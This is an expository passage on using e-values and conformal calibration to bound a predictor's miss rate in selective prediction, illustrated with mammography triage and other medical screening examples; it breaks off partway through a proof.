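# How e-values turn a calibration set into a guarantee on a predictor's miss rate

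## Calibration sets, exchangeability, p-values and e-values

In selective prediction, a trained model settles some cases by itself, and people or further tests handle the rest. The model scores every case, and those that look safe go through unchecked. Some of these turn out to be bad. With past cases whose outcomes are known, a user can apply e-values, a tool from statistical testing, to keep the expected harm from such misses within a chosen limit. The limit holds even when the model is poor, although a poor model will usually clear fewer cases.

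More than 99% of breast cancer screening mammograms show no cancer, so radiologists spend most of their reading time on normal scans. In *A novel statistical framework for quantifying risks and benefits of AI automation*, Bernstein, Chung and colleagues (2026) simulated having software clear the least suspicious scans without a human reading. They used Mirai, an open-source model that estimates one-year cancer risk, to score 114,229 mammograms from the University of California, San Francisco. Of these, 864 came from patients with a cancer confirmed within a year. Clearing every scan with a score of 0.20 or less would have removed 75% of the radiologists' caseload but left 223 cancers unread, 141 of which the radiologists had caught. A cut-off of 0.05 would have lowered the caseload reduction to 36% and the number of unread cancers to 49.

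A Spanish trial, described in the Institut national du cancer's *AI-based triage and decision support in mammography and digital tomosynthesis*, also compared a workflow of this kind with standard double reading in 31,301 women attending screening. Radiologists read only about a third of the exams, with the software's help. Allegretto's *Mammography AI approach finds more breast cancers, reduces workload* reports that cancer detection rose by 15% and recalls by almost as much.

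These figures describe scans that the researchers already had. A hospital that wants to clear scans automatically needs a statement about the next scan. If it has n past scans with known outcomes, what can it guarantee about scan n + 1?

*Conformal Selective Prediction with General Risk Control* (Bai and Jin, 2026) uses a calibration set of n labelled cases, which must not have been used to train the model. The model gives each case x a score s(x), and a low score means that the case looks safe. Cases scoring at most a threshold t are candidates for passing. The decision ψ is 1 to pass a case and 0 to send it for checking. The loss L, between 0 and 1, is the harm of passing the case. For a missed cancer, L is 1 if the patient has cancer and 0 if not. L can also be graded: if a hospital relies on a model's forecast of how long a patient will stay in intensive care, L can be the squared error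 of the forecast, rescaled to fit between 0 and 1. The loss incurred on a case is Lψ, which is zero whenever someone checks it, and the user wants the expected loss on the next case, 𝔼[Lψ], to be at most a chosen target α.

### A threshold tuned on the same cases

An obvious way to choose a threshold is to take the highest one at which the average of Lψ on the calibration set is at most α, but the average at that threshold tends to understate the error on new cases. For a threshold fixed beforehand, the calibration average is an unbiased estimate of the average on new cases. However, chance makes some thresholds look safer than they are, and picking the highest one that meets the target favours those thresholds.

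*Data-Driven Cutoff Selection for the Patient Health Questionnaire-9 Depression Screening Tool* reports an experiment that gives an idea of the size of the effect. The researchers drew samples from a large pooled database and chose the cut-off that looked best in each sample. They then compared its apparent sensitivity, the share of depressed people it caught, with the sensitivity of a fixed cut-off, a score of 8 or higher, in the full database. In samples of 100 people, the chosen cut-offs overstated sensitivity by 6.4 percentage points on average, so they understated the miss rate by the same amount. The gap was 4.9 points with 200 people, 2.2 with 500 and 1.8 with 1,000. A large calibration set reduces the problem, but it still matters for a hospital with a few hundred labelled cases.

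*Theoretical Foundations of Conformal Prediction* (Angelopoulos, Barber and Bates, 2024) shows that a small correction to the target removes the problem for 0-or-1 losses. The correction depends on an assumption about how the new case relates to the old ones.

### Exchangeability and the rank of the new case

Random variables Z₁, …, Zₙ₊₁ are exchangeable if their joint distribution stays the same under every reordering. Independent draws from one distribution are exchangeable, as are draws without replacement from a finite population. Exchangeable variables need not be independent. Angelopoulos and colleagues give the example of two variables that take the pairs (0,0) and (1,1) with probability 1/8 each and the pairs (0,1) and (1,0) with probability 3/8 each. Swapping the variables leaves their joint distribution unchanged, but they are dependent because the second is 1 with probability 1/2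 overall and only 1/4 when the first is 1.

For the hospital, exchangeability means that the next scan is like one more draw from the pool that supplied the calibration scans. The scores must be exchangeable too, so the calibration cases have to stay out of training. A model trained on them would probably score them more accurately than a new scan, and the new scan's score would then stand out. Mirai's developers trained it entirely on data from other institutions, so the San Francisco scans could serve as a calibration set.

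Suppose we know the values of n + 1 distinct exchangeable numbers but not which case each belongs to. All (n + 1)! ways of assigning them to the cases are equally likely. The new case holds any given rank, say the third lowest, in n! of these assignments, so its probability of holding that rank is n!/(n + 1)! = 1/(n + 1). *Unifying Different Theories of Conformal Prediction* (2025) describes this with a bag of n + 1 data points, where the new point is equally likely to be any of them given the bag's contents.

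The rank argument gives the exact error of the tuned threshold. Suppose for simplicity that every case is bad, with ten calibration cases and a target of 10%. The search allows one miss in ten, so the threshold can rise to just below the second-lowest calibration score. The new case is missed if its score is among the lowest two of the eleven, which happens with probability 2/11, or about 18%. With 100 calibration cases the probability is 11/101, or 10.9%, and with 1,000 it is 10.1%.

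Angelopoulos and colleagues correct for this by tuning to α − (1 − α)/n instead of α. In the example with ten cases, the target is then 1%, which allows no observed misses. The new case is missed only if it ranks lowest of the eleven, which has probability 1/11, or about 9%.

### The conformal p-value

Statisticians express the same idea with p-values. A p-value for a hypothesis is a statistic p such that, if the hypothesis is true, P(p ≤ τ) ≤ τ for every τ between 0 and 1. A p-value of 0.01 or less occurs at most 1% of the time when the hypothesis is true, so it counts as evidence against the hypothesis.

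The conformal p-value comes from ranking the new case among the calibration cases. For exchangeable numbers V₁, …, Vₙ₊₁ it is

p = (number of i from 1 to n + 1 with Vᵢ ≤ Vₙ₊₁) / (n + 1).

Without ties, the numerator is the new case's rank, so p ≤ τ means that the rank is at most τ(n + 1). Since each rank has probability 1/(n + 1), this happens with probability at most τ. Ties can only increase the numerator, which makes p larger, so the bound still holds.

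For the scans, the hypothesis to test is that the new case is bad. Give every bad case its score as V and every good case the value infinity. Nobody knows yet whether the new case is bad, so the calculation treats it as if it were:

p = (1 + number of bad calibration cases scoring at most s(xₙ₊₁)) / (n + 1).

If the new case is bad, this equals the conformal p-value of the V's. The probability that the case is bad and has p ≤ α is therefore at most α, so a hospital that passes only cases with p ≤ α keeps its expected miss within the target. Bai and Jin take this construction from earlier work by Ying Jin and Emmanuel Candès and build on it.

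In the mammogram data, a new scan with a Mirai score of exactly 0.20 would have 223 cancers at or below it, so p = 224/114,230, or 0.196%. That is just low enough for a hospital with a target of 0.2% to pass the scan. The extra 1 in the numerator hardly matters at this sample size, but it matters a lot in a small clinic, because the conformal p-value can never be less than 1/(n + 1), as *Conformal Prediction* (2020) points out. With 200 labelled scans, the smallest possible value is about 0.5%, so a clinic with a target of 0.2% could not pass any scan, however low its score. It would need at least 499 labelled scans.

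### The e-value

The p-value above counts bad cases, so it suits a loss that is either 0 or 1. When losses are graded, the user's limit applies to the average harm, and a statistic defined by its own average is easier to use.

An e-value for a hypothesis is a nonnegative statistic E whose expectation is at most 1 whenever the hypothesis is true. If the hypothesis covers several probability distributions, the bound must hold under each of them. Nothing in the definition mentions the probability of a large value, but Markov's inequality supplies a bound. Write 1{E ≥ 1/α} for the quantity that equals 1 when E reaches 1/α and 0 otherwise. Then

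1{E ≥ 1/α} ≤ αE, because αE is at least 1 whenever the left side is 1 and is never negative;

P(E ≥ 1/α) ≤ α𝔼[E] ≤ α, by taking expectations on both sides.

By Markov's inequality, an e-value of 20 or more has probability at most 5% if the hypothesis is true. The textbook *Hypothesis testing with e-values* (2024) notes that Chebyshev, Markov's advisor, apparently discovered the inequality.

Chugg, Ramdas and Grünwald (2026), in *E-values as statistical evidence*, explain e-values through betting. Suppose the hypothesis is that a coin is fair, and a $1 ticket pays $1.50 on heads and 50 cents on tails. If the coin is fair, the ticket's expected payoff is $1, so the payoff is an e-value. A bettor who starts with $1 and puts all the money into new tickets at each toss will have $57.67 after ten heads in a row. If the coin is fair, this betting has no expected profit, and by Markov's inequality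 the chance of ending with at least that much is at most 1 in 57. A larger final sum would be harder to attribute to luck, and so would be stronger evidence that the coin isn't fair.

The same kind of ticket works for ranks. Suppose 99 calibration cases and one new case are exchangeable, and a $1 ticket pays $100 if the new case has the lowest value and nothing otherwise. The new case is lowest with probability 1/100, so the expected payoff is $1. Another ticket could pay $50 if the new case is among the lowest two. We can choose any nonnegative payoffs, one for each rank, as long as we fix them in advance and their average is at most $1.

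Payoffs can also depend on the values themselves. In *E-Values Expand the Scope of Conformal Prediction*, Gauthier, Bach and Jordan (2025) take a positive number for each case and divide the new case's number by the average over all n + 1 cases. If every case's number is divided by this average, the n + 1 ratios always average 1. Exchangeability gives them the same expectation, so each has expectation 1. A new number far above the average produces a large e-value, whereas its rank would show only that it was the highest.

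A small p-value is evidence against the hypothesis, and so is a large e-value. If the hypothesis is that a scan is bad, a hospital would pass the scan when p is small or E is large. By Markov's inequality, 1/E is always a valid p-value, but 1/p need not be a valid e-value. A rank ticket that paid 1/p would pay $100 for the lowest rank, $50 for the second, $33.33 for the third and so on down to $1, an average of about $5.19 over the 100 ranks. A bettor who bought it for $1 would expect to make money even if the hypothesis were true, so a large payoff would be much weaker evidence against the hypothesis.

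We can usually conclude little from a small e-value. Chugg and colleagues point out that a ticket that always pays back exactly $1 is a valid e-value, and it stays at 1 even when the hypothesis is false. In the screening case, a low e-value is a reason to have someone look at the scan, but it doesn't show that the scan is bad.

### E-values in conformal prediction since the 1990s

Conformal prediction is a family of methods that attach guarantees to any predictor by comparing a new case with past ones. These methods usually produce a set of labels that contains the true label with a chosen probability. Angelopoulos and colleagues date the earliest work to 1998 and 1999. The precursors from the 1990s used e-values, and Vovk (2020) recalls in *Cross-conformal e-prediction* that these were then called i-values.

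Vovk's example, from work with Alex Gammerman and Vladimir Vapnik, has the same form as the rank ticket. A support vector machine is a classifier whose boundary depends on only some of its training examples, the support vectors. To test a proposed label, the method adds the new example with that label to the data and trains the machine on all m examples. If the new example becomes a support vector, the e-value is m divided by the number of support vectors; otherwise it is 0. If there are 100 examples and the new one is among ten support vectors, the e-value is 10, which is mild evidence that the proposed label is wrong.

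P-values soon took over, mainly because they made the guarantee easier to state. Vovk's 2020 note still found little use for plain conformal e-prediction, but it recommended e-values for combining results from several splits of the data. *Fuzzy Prediction Sets* (2025) identifies the note as the first explicit link between e-values and modern conformal prediction. According to Chugg and colleagues, e-values became a subject of study in their own right at about the same time.

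Interest in e-values has grown since then. Gauthier and colleagues used them for data that arrive in batches, for fixed-size prediction sets and for cases where experts disagree about the label. *Conformal e-prediction in the presence of confounding* (2026) and *Aggregation in conformal e-classification* (2026) develop the approach further. Bai and Jin applied it to the decision to pass a case, using a risk-adjusted e-value, which still has expectation at most 1 after being multiplied by the unknown loss.

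## Three quantities that are called the miss rate

A limit on 𝔼[Lψ] restricts misses as a fraction of all incoming cases. Medical papers often use a different denominator. *Faecal immunochemical test for patients with 'high-risk' bowel symptoms*, a study of a stool test for bowel cancer, uses "CRC miss rate" for the percentage of colorectal cancers that the test would miss. *A Systematic Review of Studies Comparing Diagnostic Clinical Prediction Rules* reports missed cases as a percentage of the patients classified as free of the disease. The same misses can give figures that differ more than a hundredfold, so a 1% target means little unless the user specifies the denominator.

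For a plain miss, where L is 1 if the case is bad and 0 otherwise, the definitions are:

- The marginal miss rate is P(bad and passed), which equals 𝔼[Lψ].
- The conditional miss rate is P(passed | bad), the probability that a bad case gets through. It equals 1 minus the sensitivity, and many papers call it the false negative rate.
- The share of misses among passed cases is the number of misses in a batch divided by the number of cases passed, in expectation. For a batch of m cases it is 𝔼[ΣLⱼψⱼ / max(1, Σψⱼ)]. The maximum in the denominator sets the share to zero when nothing passes.

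Suppose a hospital has 10,000 cases, of which 200 are bad. It passes 9,000 cases, and 40 of those are bad.

| | Bad | Good | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Passed | 40 | 8,960 | 9,000 |
| Checked | 160 | 840 | 1,000 |
| Total | 200 | 9,800 | 10,000 |

The 40 misses are 0.4% of all cases, 20% of the bad cases and 0.44% of the passed cases. The hospital could truthfully advertise that it misses four cases in a thousand, even though it misses one in five of the bad cases.

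Real screening data show the same spread. In the mammograms that Bernstein and colleagues analysed, a cut-off of 0.20 passed 85,220 scans, 223 of them with cancer. *Retrospective evaluation of a CE-marked AI system* (Hovda, Larsen and colleagues, 2025) reports a commercial system's scores for just over a million examinations from Norway's national programme. Passing the 70% of examinations with the lowest scores would have let through 732 of the 7,789 cancers.

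| | Marginal miss rate | Conditional miss rate | Share among passed |
|---|---|---|---|
| Worked example | 0.4% | 20% | 0.44% |
| San Francisco | 0.20% | 25.8% | 0.26% |
| Norway | 0.07% | 9.4% | 0.10% |

The figures also depend on which cases count as bad. Of the 732 Norwegian cancers, 625 were interval cancers, which were discovered after a screening round in which the radiologists had not found them. If only cancers detected by screening count, the conditional miss rate drops to 107 out of 5,977, or 1.8%. Bernstein and colleagues similarly report that the share among passed scans falls from 0.26% to 0.17% when they leave out the cancers that the radiologists also missed.

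### How the rates are related

Let π be the proportion of cases that are bad and r the proportion that the hospital passes. By the definition of conditional probability,

P(bad and passed) = π × P(passed | bad) = r × P(bad | passed).

In the worked example, 0.02 × 0.20 and 0.90 × 0.0044 both come to 0.004. Since π and r are at most 1, the marginal miss rate can't exceed either of the other two probabilities.

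Bai and Jin note that the share among passed cases approaches the last probability, P(bad | passed), in large batches. In small batches the two can differ. For a batch of one, the formula for the share reduces to Lψ, so the expected share is the marginal miss rate.

If the marginal miss rate is at most α, the conditional miss rate is at most α/π. With 2% of cases bad, a marginal target of 0.4% allows a conditional miss rate of up to 20%, as in the table. If α is at least π, the bound is 100% or more, so it doesn't limit the conditional miss rate. For example, a hospital with 2% bad cases and a 5% marginal target can pass every case without looking at any scores. It then misses every bad case, but its marginal miss rate is 2%, which meets the target.

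This also happens with real models. *A Quiet Failure in Calibrated Virtual Screening* (Tursunbadalov and Tursunbadalov, 2026) tested conformal prediction on four drug-discovery datasets, with the target that 90% of compounds get a label set containing the true label. In one dataset, 112 of 1,480 compounds had failed clinical trials because they were toxic. That is 7.6%, less than the 10% error allowance, so the guarantee would have held even if the method had been wrong about every toxic compound. The sets contained the true label for only 4.2% of the toxic compounds. *Predicted Class Correction* (2026) explains that overall coverage is the average of each class's coverage, weighted by how common the class is, so the frequent classes dominate it.

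When bad cases are more common, the marginal guarantee offers some protection, but it can still be weak. *A Deployment Audit of Release-Side Risk in Conformal Triage under Prevalence Shift* (Li, Liu and colleagues, 2026) examines 123 lung cancer patients, 28 of whom died within two years. At a 10% target, the guarantee allows errors for up to 44% of the patients who died. After one model's scores were adjusted to match the death rate in this group, the resulting rule released 57.5% of all patients without review, including 39% of those who died. Overall coverage barely changed, from 91.7% before the adjustment to 91.0% after it, so to anyone checking only coverage, the large reduction in review work would have seemed to have no downside.

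The same reasoning applies to the share among passed cases, where the bound is roughly α/r. A rule that passes few cases can therefore meet a marginal target while most of what it passes is bad. *Selection by Prediction with Conformal p-values* (Jin and Candès, 2022) gives an example from the search for HIV drugs, using data in which only 3% of the molecules were active. Jin and Candès selected the molecules that conformal prediction labelled only as active, with an error target of 10%. The method met the target over all molecules, but it selected only about a tenth of them, and about 80% of those were inactive.

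### Calibrating on bad cases only

A hospital that wants a conditional miss rate of at most β could set its marginal target to βπ, where π is the proportion of bad cases. If π is 2% and β is 5%, the marginal target is 0.1%. But the hospital has to know π, and π can change. If π fell to 1%, the hospital could still miss 10% of bad cases with a marginal miss rate of 0.1%.

Ranking the new case among the bad calibration cases alone avoids this problem. Jin and Candès describe the idea in an appendix. If the calibration set contains m bad cases, the p-value becomes

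p = (1 + number of bad calibration cases scoring at most s(xₙ₊₁)) / (m + 1).

The earlier conformal p-value had n + 1 in the denominator but was otherwise the same. If the new case is bad, it is exchangeable with the m bad calibration cases, so the earlier rank argument gives P(p ≤ β | bad) ≤ β. A hospital that passes only cases with p ≤ β therefore keeps its conditional miss rate within β, on average over calibration sets. The calculation doesn't use the good cases, so a clinic could take its bad cases from a disease registry, provided they resemble the bad cases it will see.

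The smallest possible p-value is now 1/(m + 1), so ranks cannot certify any target below that. A 10% target needs at least 9 bad cases, a 5% target needs 19 and a 1% target needs 99. If the hospital has to find bad cases by labelling ordinary cases, of which 2% are bad, it needs about 450, 950 and 4,950 labels on average. In the San Francisco mammograms, where 0.76% of scans had cancer, finding 99 cancers would take about 13,100 scans.

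These totals are close to the number of labelled cases the marginal route would require. A marginal target of 0.1% needs at least 999, compared with about 950 for the equivalent 5% target on bad cases. A hospital needs this many under either method because the cases it wants to protect are rare.

A calibration set large enough to contain nine deaths on average may also contain fewer. At the lung cancer data's death rate of 22.8%, about 40 patients would include nine deaths on average, but Li and colleagues calculate that a hospital would need 55 to have at least a 90% chance of getting nine. Their main experiment had only 31 calibration patients, about seven of whom died, and the rule sent 96% of patients to review. With 61 calibration patients and about 14 deaths, it still sent 85%. At that size, the method can release only patients who look safer than all 14 who died, which corresponds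 to a miss rate of 1/15, or 6.7%. The observed rate was 6.6%.

Tursunbadalov and Tursunbadalov found a similar trade-off. With a separate threshold for each class, coverage of the toxic compounds rose from 4.2% to 94.6%, but the average set grew from 0.99 labels to 1.75. Since there are only two labels, at least three-quarters of the compounds must have received both, and a laboratory would have to test them to find out which label was right.

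The method works better when bad cases are plentiful and the model separates them well. *OraRefer* (Mukherjee, Singh and colleagues, 2026) used smartphone photographs to decide which patients to refer for possible oral cancer. More than half of its 714 patients had cancer or a disorder that can precede it, so each calibration set contained 60 to 62 such patients. With 61 of them and a 10% target, the threshold is the sixth-lowest score, and a new patient with disease falls below it with probability 6/62, or 9.7%. In testing, the rule missed 9.4% of patients with disease and correctly spared 79% of the others from referral. A separate guarantee for cancer would have been much harder to give, because some calibration sets had only eight cancer patients, and with eight the lowest miss rate that a rank-based threshold can guarantee is 1/9, or 11%.

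### Graded losses

Two of the definitions carry over unchanged when L can take any value between 0 and 1. The marginal miss rate, 𝔼[Lψ], becomes the expected harm per incoming case, and the share among passed cases becomes the average harm per passed case. The conditional miss rate doesn't carry over directly, because a graded loss doesn't divide cases into good and bad. One option is to call a case bad if its loss exceeds a chosen cut-off. Another is to use 𝔼[Lψ]/𝔼[L], the fraction of all the potential harm that gets through, which equals the conditional miss rate when the loss is 0 or 1. As with a 0-or-1 loss, if 𝔼[L] is already below α, the user can pass every case and still meet the marginal guarantee.

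In medical imaging, a natural loss is the fraction of a lesion that the software fails to mark. *Conformal Risk Control* (Angelopoulos, Bates and colleagues, 2022) calibrates a model that outlines polyps in images of the gut. The method uses the calibration losses to pick a threshold, which determines how many pixels the software marks as polyp, so that the expected loss on the next image is at most α. With 1,000 calibration images and a target of 10%, the average fraction missed was 9.87% over 1,000 random splits of the data. The fraction is defined only for images that contain a polyp, so this rate is conditional on a polyp being present.

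An average of 10% could mean that the software misses a tenth of every polyp, or that it misses one polyp in ten completely. A doctor would probably mind the second much more. If so, a better loss would be 1 when the software misses most of the polyp and 0 otherwise. *Region-aware error triage for medical image segmentation with groupwise conformal risk control* (2026) takes the outline as given and measures the share of the outline's errors that the user isn't warned about.

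Suppose a hospital forecasts the length of intensive-care stays and caps both the forecasts and the recorded stays at 30 days. The squared error is then at most 900, and L is the squared error divided by 900. A forecast that is off by 3 days has a loss of 0.01, and one off by 15 days has a loss of 0.25. A marginal target of 0.01 limits the average squared error to 9, counting zero for every patient whose forecast the hospital doesn't use. If the hospital uses the forecasts for only a fifth of patients, the average squared error for those patients can reach 45, a typical error of almost 7 days. Applying the same target to the share among passed cases would keep the typical error of the forecasts in use to about 3 days.

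### Which rate to control

Bai and Jin call 𝔼[Lψ] the marginal deployment risk and recommend it when there is a fixed limit on total harm. If each of m cases has a marginal risk of at most α, the expected total harm is at most αm, however many cases pass. A hospital that reads 10,000 scans a year and can tolerate 40 missed cancers would set α to 0.4%. The limit stays the same when fewer scans pass, so it would still allow 40 missed cancers if only 100 scans passed.

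Their selective deployment risk is the share of misses among passed cases, or the average loss per passed case when losses are graded. It suits a quality standard for whatever goes through unchecked, and they control it with a procedure that decides a whole batch together. In one of their examples, a model ranks possible diagnoses and doctors test for each in turn until they reach the right one. The loss is the fraction of the list they work through. With 20 possible diagnoses, 100 patients and α = 0.1, a marginal guarantee limits the expected total to 200 tests. If the hospital relies on the model for only 20 patients, that could average ten tests each. A selective guarantee would limit the expected average to two tests per patient for whom the hospital uses the model.

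Neither of these is enough if the user has a duty to each bad case. Jin and Candès suggest that an employer worried about fairness could limit the proportion of qualified people among the applicants it screens out. Suppose 20 of 1,000 applicants are qualified, and the software rejects 900 people, 15 of them qualified. Only 1.7% of the rejected applicants are qualified, but the software has rejected three-quarters of the qualified applicants. To protect them, the employer would have to limit the conditional miss rate.

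Bai and Jin's marginal method can control the conditional rate, though they don't give that rate its own name. If the calibration set contains only bad cases, a marginal guarantee for the next bad case limits the probability of passing it.

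## Building the e-value from calibration losses

When a hospital decides whether to pass a case, it doesn't know the loss L, because the label is missing. Bai and Jin therefore base the decision on a statistic that the hospital can compute without the label. They call a nonnegative statistic E a risk-adjusted e-value if

𝔼[LE] ≤ 1.

A large E is evidence that L is small. A hospital that passes only cases with E ≥ 1/α keeps its expected loss at or below α.

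The constant 1 meets the definition because L is at most 1, but it is useless because it never reaches 1/α. The statistic 1/L would also meet the definition if E could depend on the new label. The aim is to make E large for cases that look safe, without using L.

If the loss is 0 or 1, LE equals E for bad cases and 0 for good ones, so the definition limits E only when the case is bad. Lee and Ren (2026), in *Selection from Hierarchical Data with Conformal e-values*, use this version for what they call random hypotheses, such as "this applicant will perform badly", which is true of some applicants and false of others. The bound for an ordinary e-value applies when the hypothesis is true, but this one applies to the average over all cases, with good cases counting as zero. If 2% of cases are bad, E can average as much as 50 among them, since 0.02 × 50 = 1. The threshold for a 5% target is only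 20, so, as before, the guarantee doesn't protect the bad cases.

### A ratio with expectation at most 1

Take a threshold t that the hospital fixed before seeing any of the data. Let Aᵢ be 1 if case i scores at most t and 0 otherwise, so that LᵢAᵢ is the loss from case i if the hospital passes everything up to t. Bai and Jin start from the ratio

R = (n + 1)Lₙ₊₁Aₙ₊₁ / (L₁A₁ + … + LₙAₙ + Lₙ₊₁Aₙ₊₁),

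which we set to 0 if the denominator is 0. The denominator is the total loss over all n + 1 cases, and R is the new case's share of that total, multiplied by n + 1.

The symmetry argument is the same as for the ratio that Gauthier and colleagues use. Let Rⱼ be the same ratio with case j in the numerator. The n + 1 ratios sum to n + 1, or to 0 if no losses are below the threshold. They have equal expectations by exchangeability, so each expectation is at most 1.

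Vovk states the general principle for a rule that gives every case a nonnegative number. If the numbers average at most 1, and reordering the cases only reorders the numbers, then the new case's number is an e-value.

Dividing R by Lₙ₊₁ leaves a statistic whose product with the loss has expectation at most 1. Its denominator still contains Lₙ₊₁, which the hospital doesn't know. With a fixed threshold, the hospital can replace the unknown loss by 1, its largest possible value:

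E = (n + 1)Aₙ₊₁ / (L₁A₁ + … + LₙAₙ + 1).

This can only increase the denominator, so LE is at most R and E is valid. Replacing the unknown loss with 0 would not work. With one calibration case and one new case, both bad and both below the threshold, the statistic would always be 2/1 = 2, so the expectation of LE would also be 2.

Suppose a hospital has nine calibration cases with graded losses. The bottom row of the table gives the running total of the losses, starting from the case with the lowest score.

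| Score | 0.05 | 0.10 | 0.15 | 0.25 | 0.30 | 0.40 | 0.55 | 0.70 | 0.85 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Loss | 0 | 0.1 | 0 | 0.3 | 0.2 | 0.6 | 0.5 | 0.9 | 1.0 |
| Running total | 0 | 0.1 | 0.1 | 0.4 | 0.6 | 1.2 | 1.7 | 2.6 | 3.6 |

The target is 20%, so a case needs an e-value of at least 5 to pass. The new case scores 0.20. If t is fixed at 0.20, its e-value is 10/(0.1 + 1), or 9.1, so it passes, but a case scoring 0.21 would get 0. If t is fixed at 0.85, every case scoring 0.85 or less gets 10/(3.6 + 1), or 2.2, so none passes. A good threshold lies between these two values, but the hospital needs the losses to find it.

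The proof doesn't require Aᵢ to be 0 or 1. Any nonnegative weights would work if they treat all the cases alike, such as Aᵢ = 1 − s(xᵢ), which declines gradually as the score rises. In the example, the weighted calibration losses would add up to 1.46, and the new case would get 10 × 0.8/(1.46 + 0.8) = 3.5. Even a case with a score of 0 would get only 10/2.46 = 4.1, so the hospital would never pass anything. Bai and Jin chose the all-or-nothing form for this reason. The bound on the expected loss is tight only if E is always either 0 or exactly 1/α. Any positive value below 1/α uses up part of the allowed expectation without letting a case pass, and any excess above 1/α uses up more of it without letting any more cases pass.

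### Letting the data choose the threshold

A data-dependent threshold can break the symmetry argument. Consider one calibration case and one new case, with independent scores U₁ and U₂ that are uniform between 0 and 1. Both cases are bad, so both losses are 1 and the ratio is R = 2A₂/(A₁ + A₂). Suppose the hospital looks at U₁ before choosing the threshold, and sets it just below U₁ if U₁ exceeds 1/2 and at 1 otherwise.

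- If U₁ is at most 1/2, both cases fall below the threshold and R = 1. This has probability 1/2, so it contributes 0.5 to the expectation.
- If U₁ exceeds 1/2, the calibration case lies above the threshold. R is then 2 if U₂ is lower than U₁ and 0 otherwise. Given U₁ = u, the expected value is 2u, and integrating this from 1/2 to 1 gives 0.75.

The expectation of R is now 1.25, so R no longer meets the bound. The two ratios still add up to 2 or 0, but their expectations are no longer equal. The calibration case's ratio is 1 when U₁ is at most 1/2 and 0 otherwise, so it averages only 0.5. The threshold often excludes the calibration case's loss, but it never excludes the new case's loss because of its score.

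A small change to the threshold brings the expectation of R back to 1. The threshold is now just below the higher of the two scores if that score exceeds 1/2, and 1 otherwise. When the higher score exceeds 1/2, only the lower-scoring case counts. The new case is equally likely to be either one, so R is 2 or 0 with equal probability and averages 1. When neither score exceeds 1/2, R is exactly 1.

The threshold can depend on the n + 1 cases as long as it doesn't depend on their order. Swapping the new case with calibration case j then swaps their ratios without changing the threshold, so the earlier proof still holds.

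It can be hard to tell whether a threshold meets this condition. Lee and Ren study data that come in groups, such as job applicants from different regions, and draw one calibration case from each group. They show that a natural extension of the usual p-value procedure is equivalent to using a ratio much like R. The ratio's threshold depends on how many test cases score below that threshold, including other cases from the new case's own group. The ratio is valid when each group has one member, but not in general. They construct an example in which the share of wrong selections far exceeds the target. To get valid e-values, they leave the new case's group out of the count that sets the threshold.

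### A threshold for each possible loss

A natural symmetric choice is the highest score at which the average loss over all n + 1 cases stays within some limit γ. Finding it requires the new case's loss, so Bai and Jin repeat the calculation for every value ℓ that the loss could take. If the new loss were ℓ, the estimated loss at threshold t would be

F(t; ℓ) = (Σᵢ Lᵢ1{s(xᵢ) ≤ t} + ℓ1{s(xₙ₊₁) ≤ t}) / (n + 1),

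where the sum runs over the n calibration cases. Let t(ℓ) be the largest of the n + 1 observed scores at which F(t; ℓ) is at most γ. If there is no such score, t(ℓ) is minus infinity and nothing falls below it. Bai and Jin's e-value is

E = inf over ℓ in [0, 1] of (n + 1)1{s(xₙ₊₁) ≤ t(ℓ)} / (Σᵢ Lᵢ1{s(xᵢ) ≤ t(ℓ)} + ℓ1{s(xₙ₊₁) ≤ t(ℓ)}),

and E is 0 if any t(ℓ) is minus infinity. The infimum is the largest number that none of the ratios falls below, which here is simply the smallest ratio. It runs over the possible losses of the new case, and each possible loss selects its own threshold. The hospital fixes γ in advance, and Bai and Jin recommend setting it equal to α.

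With the nine calibration cases and γ = 0.2, the total loss below the threshold can be at most 0.2 × 10 = 2. The calculation for the new case, which has a score of 0.20, is as follows.

| Possible loss ℓ | Threshold t(ℓ) | Ratio | Smallest value |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 to 0.3 | 0.55 | 10/(1.7 + ℓ) | 5 at ℓ = 0.3 |
| Above 0.3, up to 0.8 | 0.40 | 10/(1.2 + ℓ) | 5 at ℓ = 0.8 |
| Above 0.8, up to 1 | 0.30 | 10/(0.6 + ℓ) | 6.25 at ℓ = 1 |

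The e-value is 5, just enough for a target of 20%. A larger ℓ uses up more of the allowance, which lowers the threshold and removes some calibration losses from the denominator, so the largest possible loss doesn't give the smallest ratio.

If the new case scored 0.50 instead, its e-value would be 0, because one possible loss that gives a ratio of 0 is enough. A loss of 0.3 would still give a ratio of 5, but with ℓ = 1 the total at 0.50 would be 1.2 + 1 = 2.2. That exceeds 2, so the threshold would drop to 0.40, below the new score, and the ratio would be 0.

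More generally, the e-value is either 0 or at least 1/γ, because a positive ratio is 1 divided by an estimated loss of at most γ. It is also at most n + 1, because with ℓ = 1 the denominator of a positive ratio is at least 1.

Skipping the search can fail here, even though a fixed threshold needed only ℓ = 1. For example, suppose three cases have losses 0.5, 1 and 1 in order of increasing score, and each is the new case with probability 1/3. With γ = 0.5, the total allowance is 1.5.

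| New case | Its loss | E with ℓ = 1 only | Loss × E | E with the infimum | Loss × E |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Lowest score | 0.5 | 3 | 1.5 | 2 | 1 |
| Middle score | 1 | 2 | 2 | 2 | 2 |
| Highest score | 1 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| Average | | | 1.17 | | 1 |

The difference comes from the top row, where the new case has the lowest score. If we assume its loss is 1, the middle case does not fit within the allowance, so the denominator is 1 and the ratio is 3. If we use the new case's true loss of 0.5, the middle case fits, so the denominator is 1.5 and the ratio is 2. Using only ℓ = 1 therefore overstates the evidence and raises the average of LE above 1. In this example both versions pass the same cases at a target of 0.5, but a method that uses the size of the e-value would need the valid version.

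### Why the expectation is at most 1

Bai and Jin's proof compares E with the ratio the hospital would use if it knew the true loss, Lₙ₊₁. Let T = t(Lₙ₊₁) be the threshold that this loss selects, and redefine Aᵢ as 1 if s(xᵢ) ≤ T and 0 otherwise.

1. The true loss is one of the values that ℓ can take, and the infimum is no larger than the ratio at any of them. Therefore

   E ≤ (n + 1)Aₙ₊₁ / (L₁A₁ + … + Lₙ₊₁Aₙ₊₁).

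The right-hand side depends on the unknown label, but E doesn't, and the hospital only has to compute E.

2. Multiplying both sides by Lₙ₊₁ gives

   Lₙ₊₁E ≤ (n + 1)Lₙ₊₁Aₙ₊₁ / (L₁A₁ + … + Lₙ₊₁Aₙ₊₁).

   If the new loss is 0, both sides are 0. Otherwise the right-hand side is the ratio R with threshold T.

3. T treats all n + 1 cases alike. With the true loss in place of ℓ, the estimated loss F(t; Lₙ₊₁) is the plain average of Lᵢ1{s(xᵢ) ≤ t} over the n + 1 cases. Their order doesn't affect it, so it doesn't affect T either.

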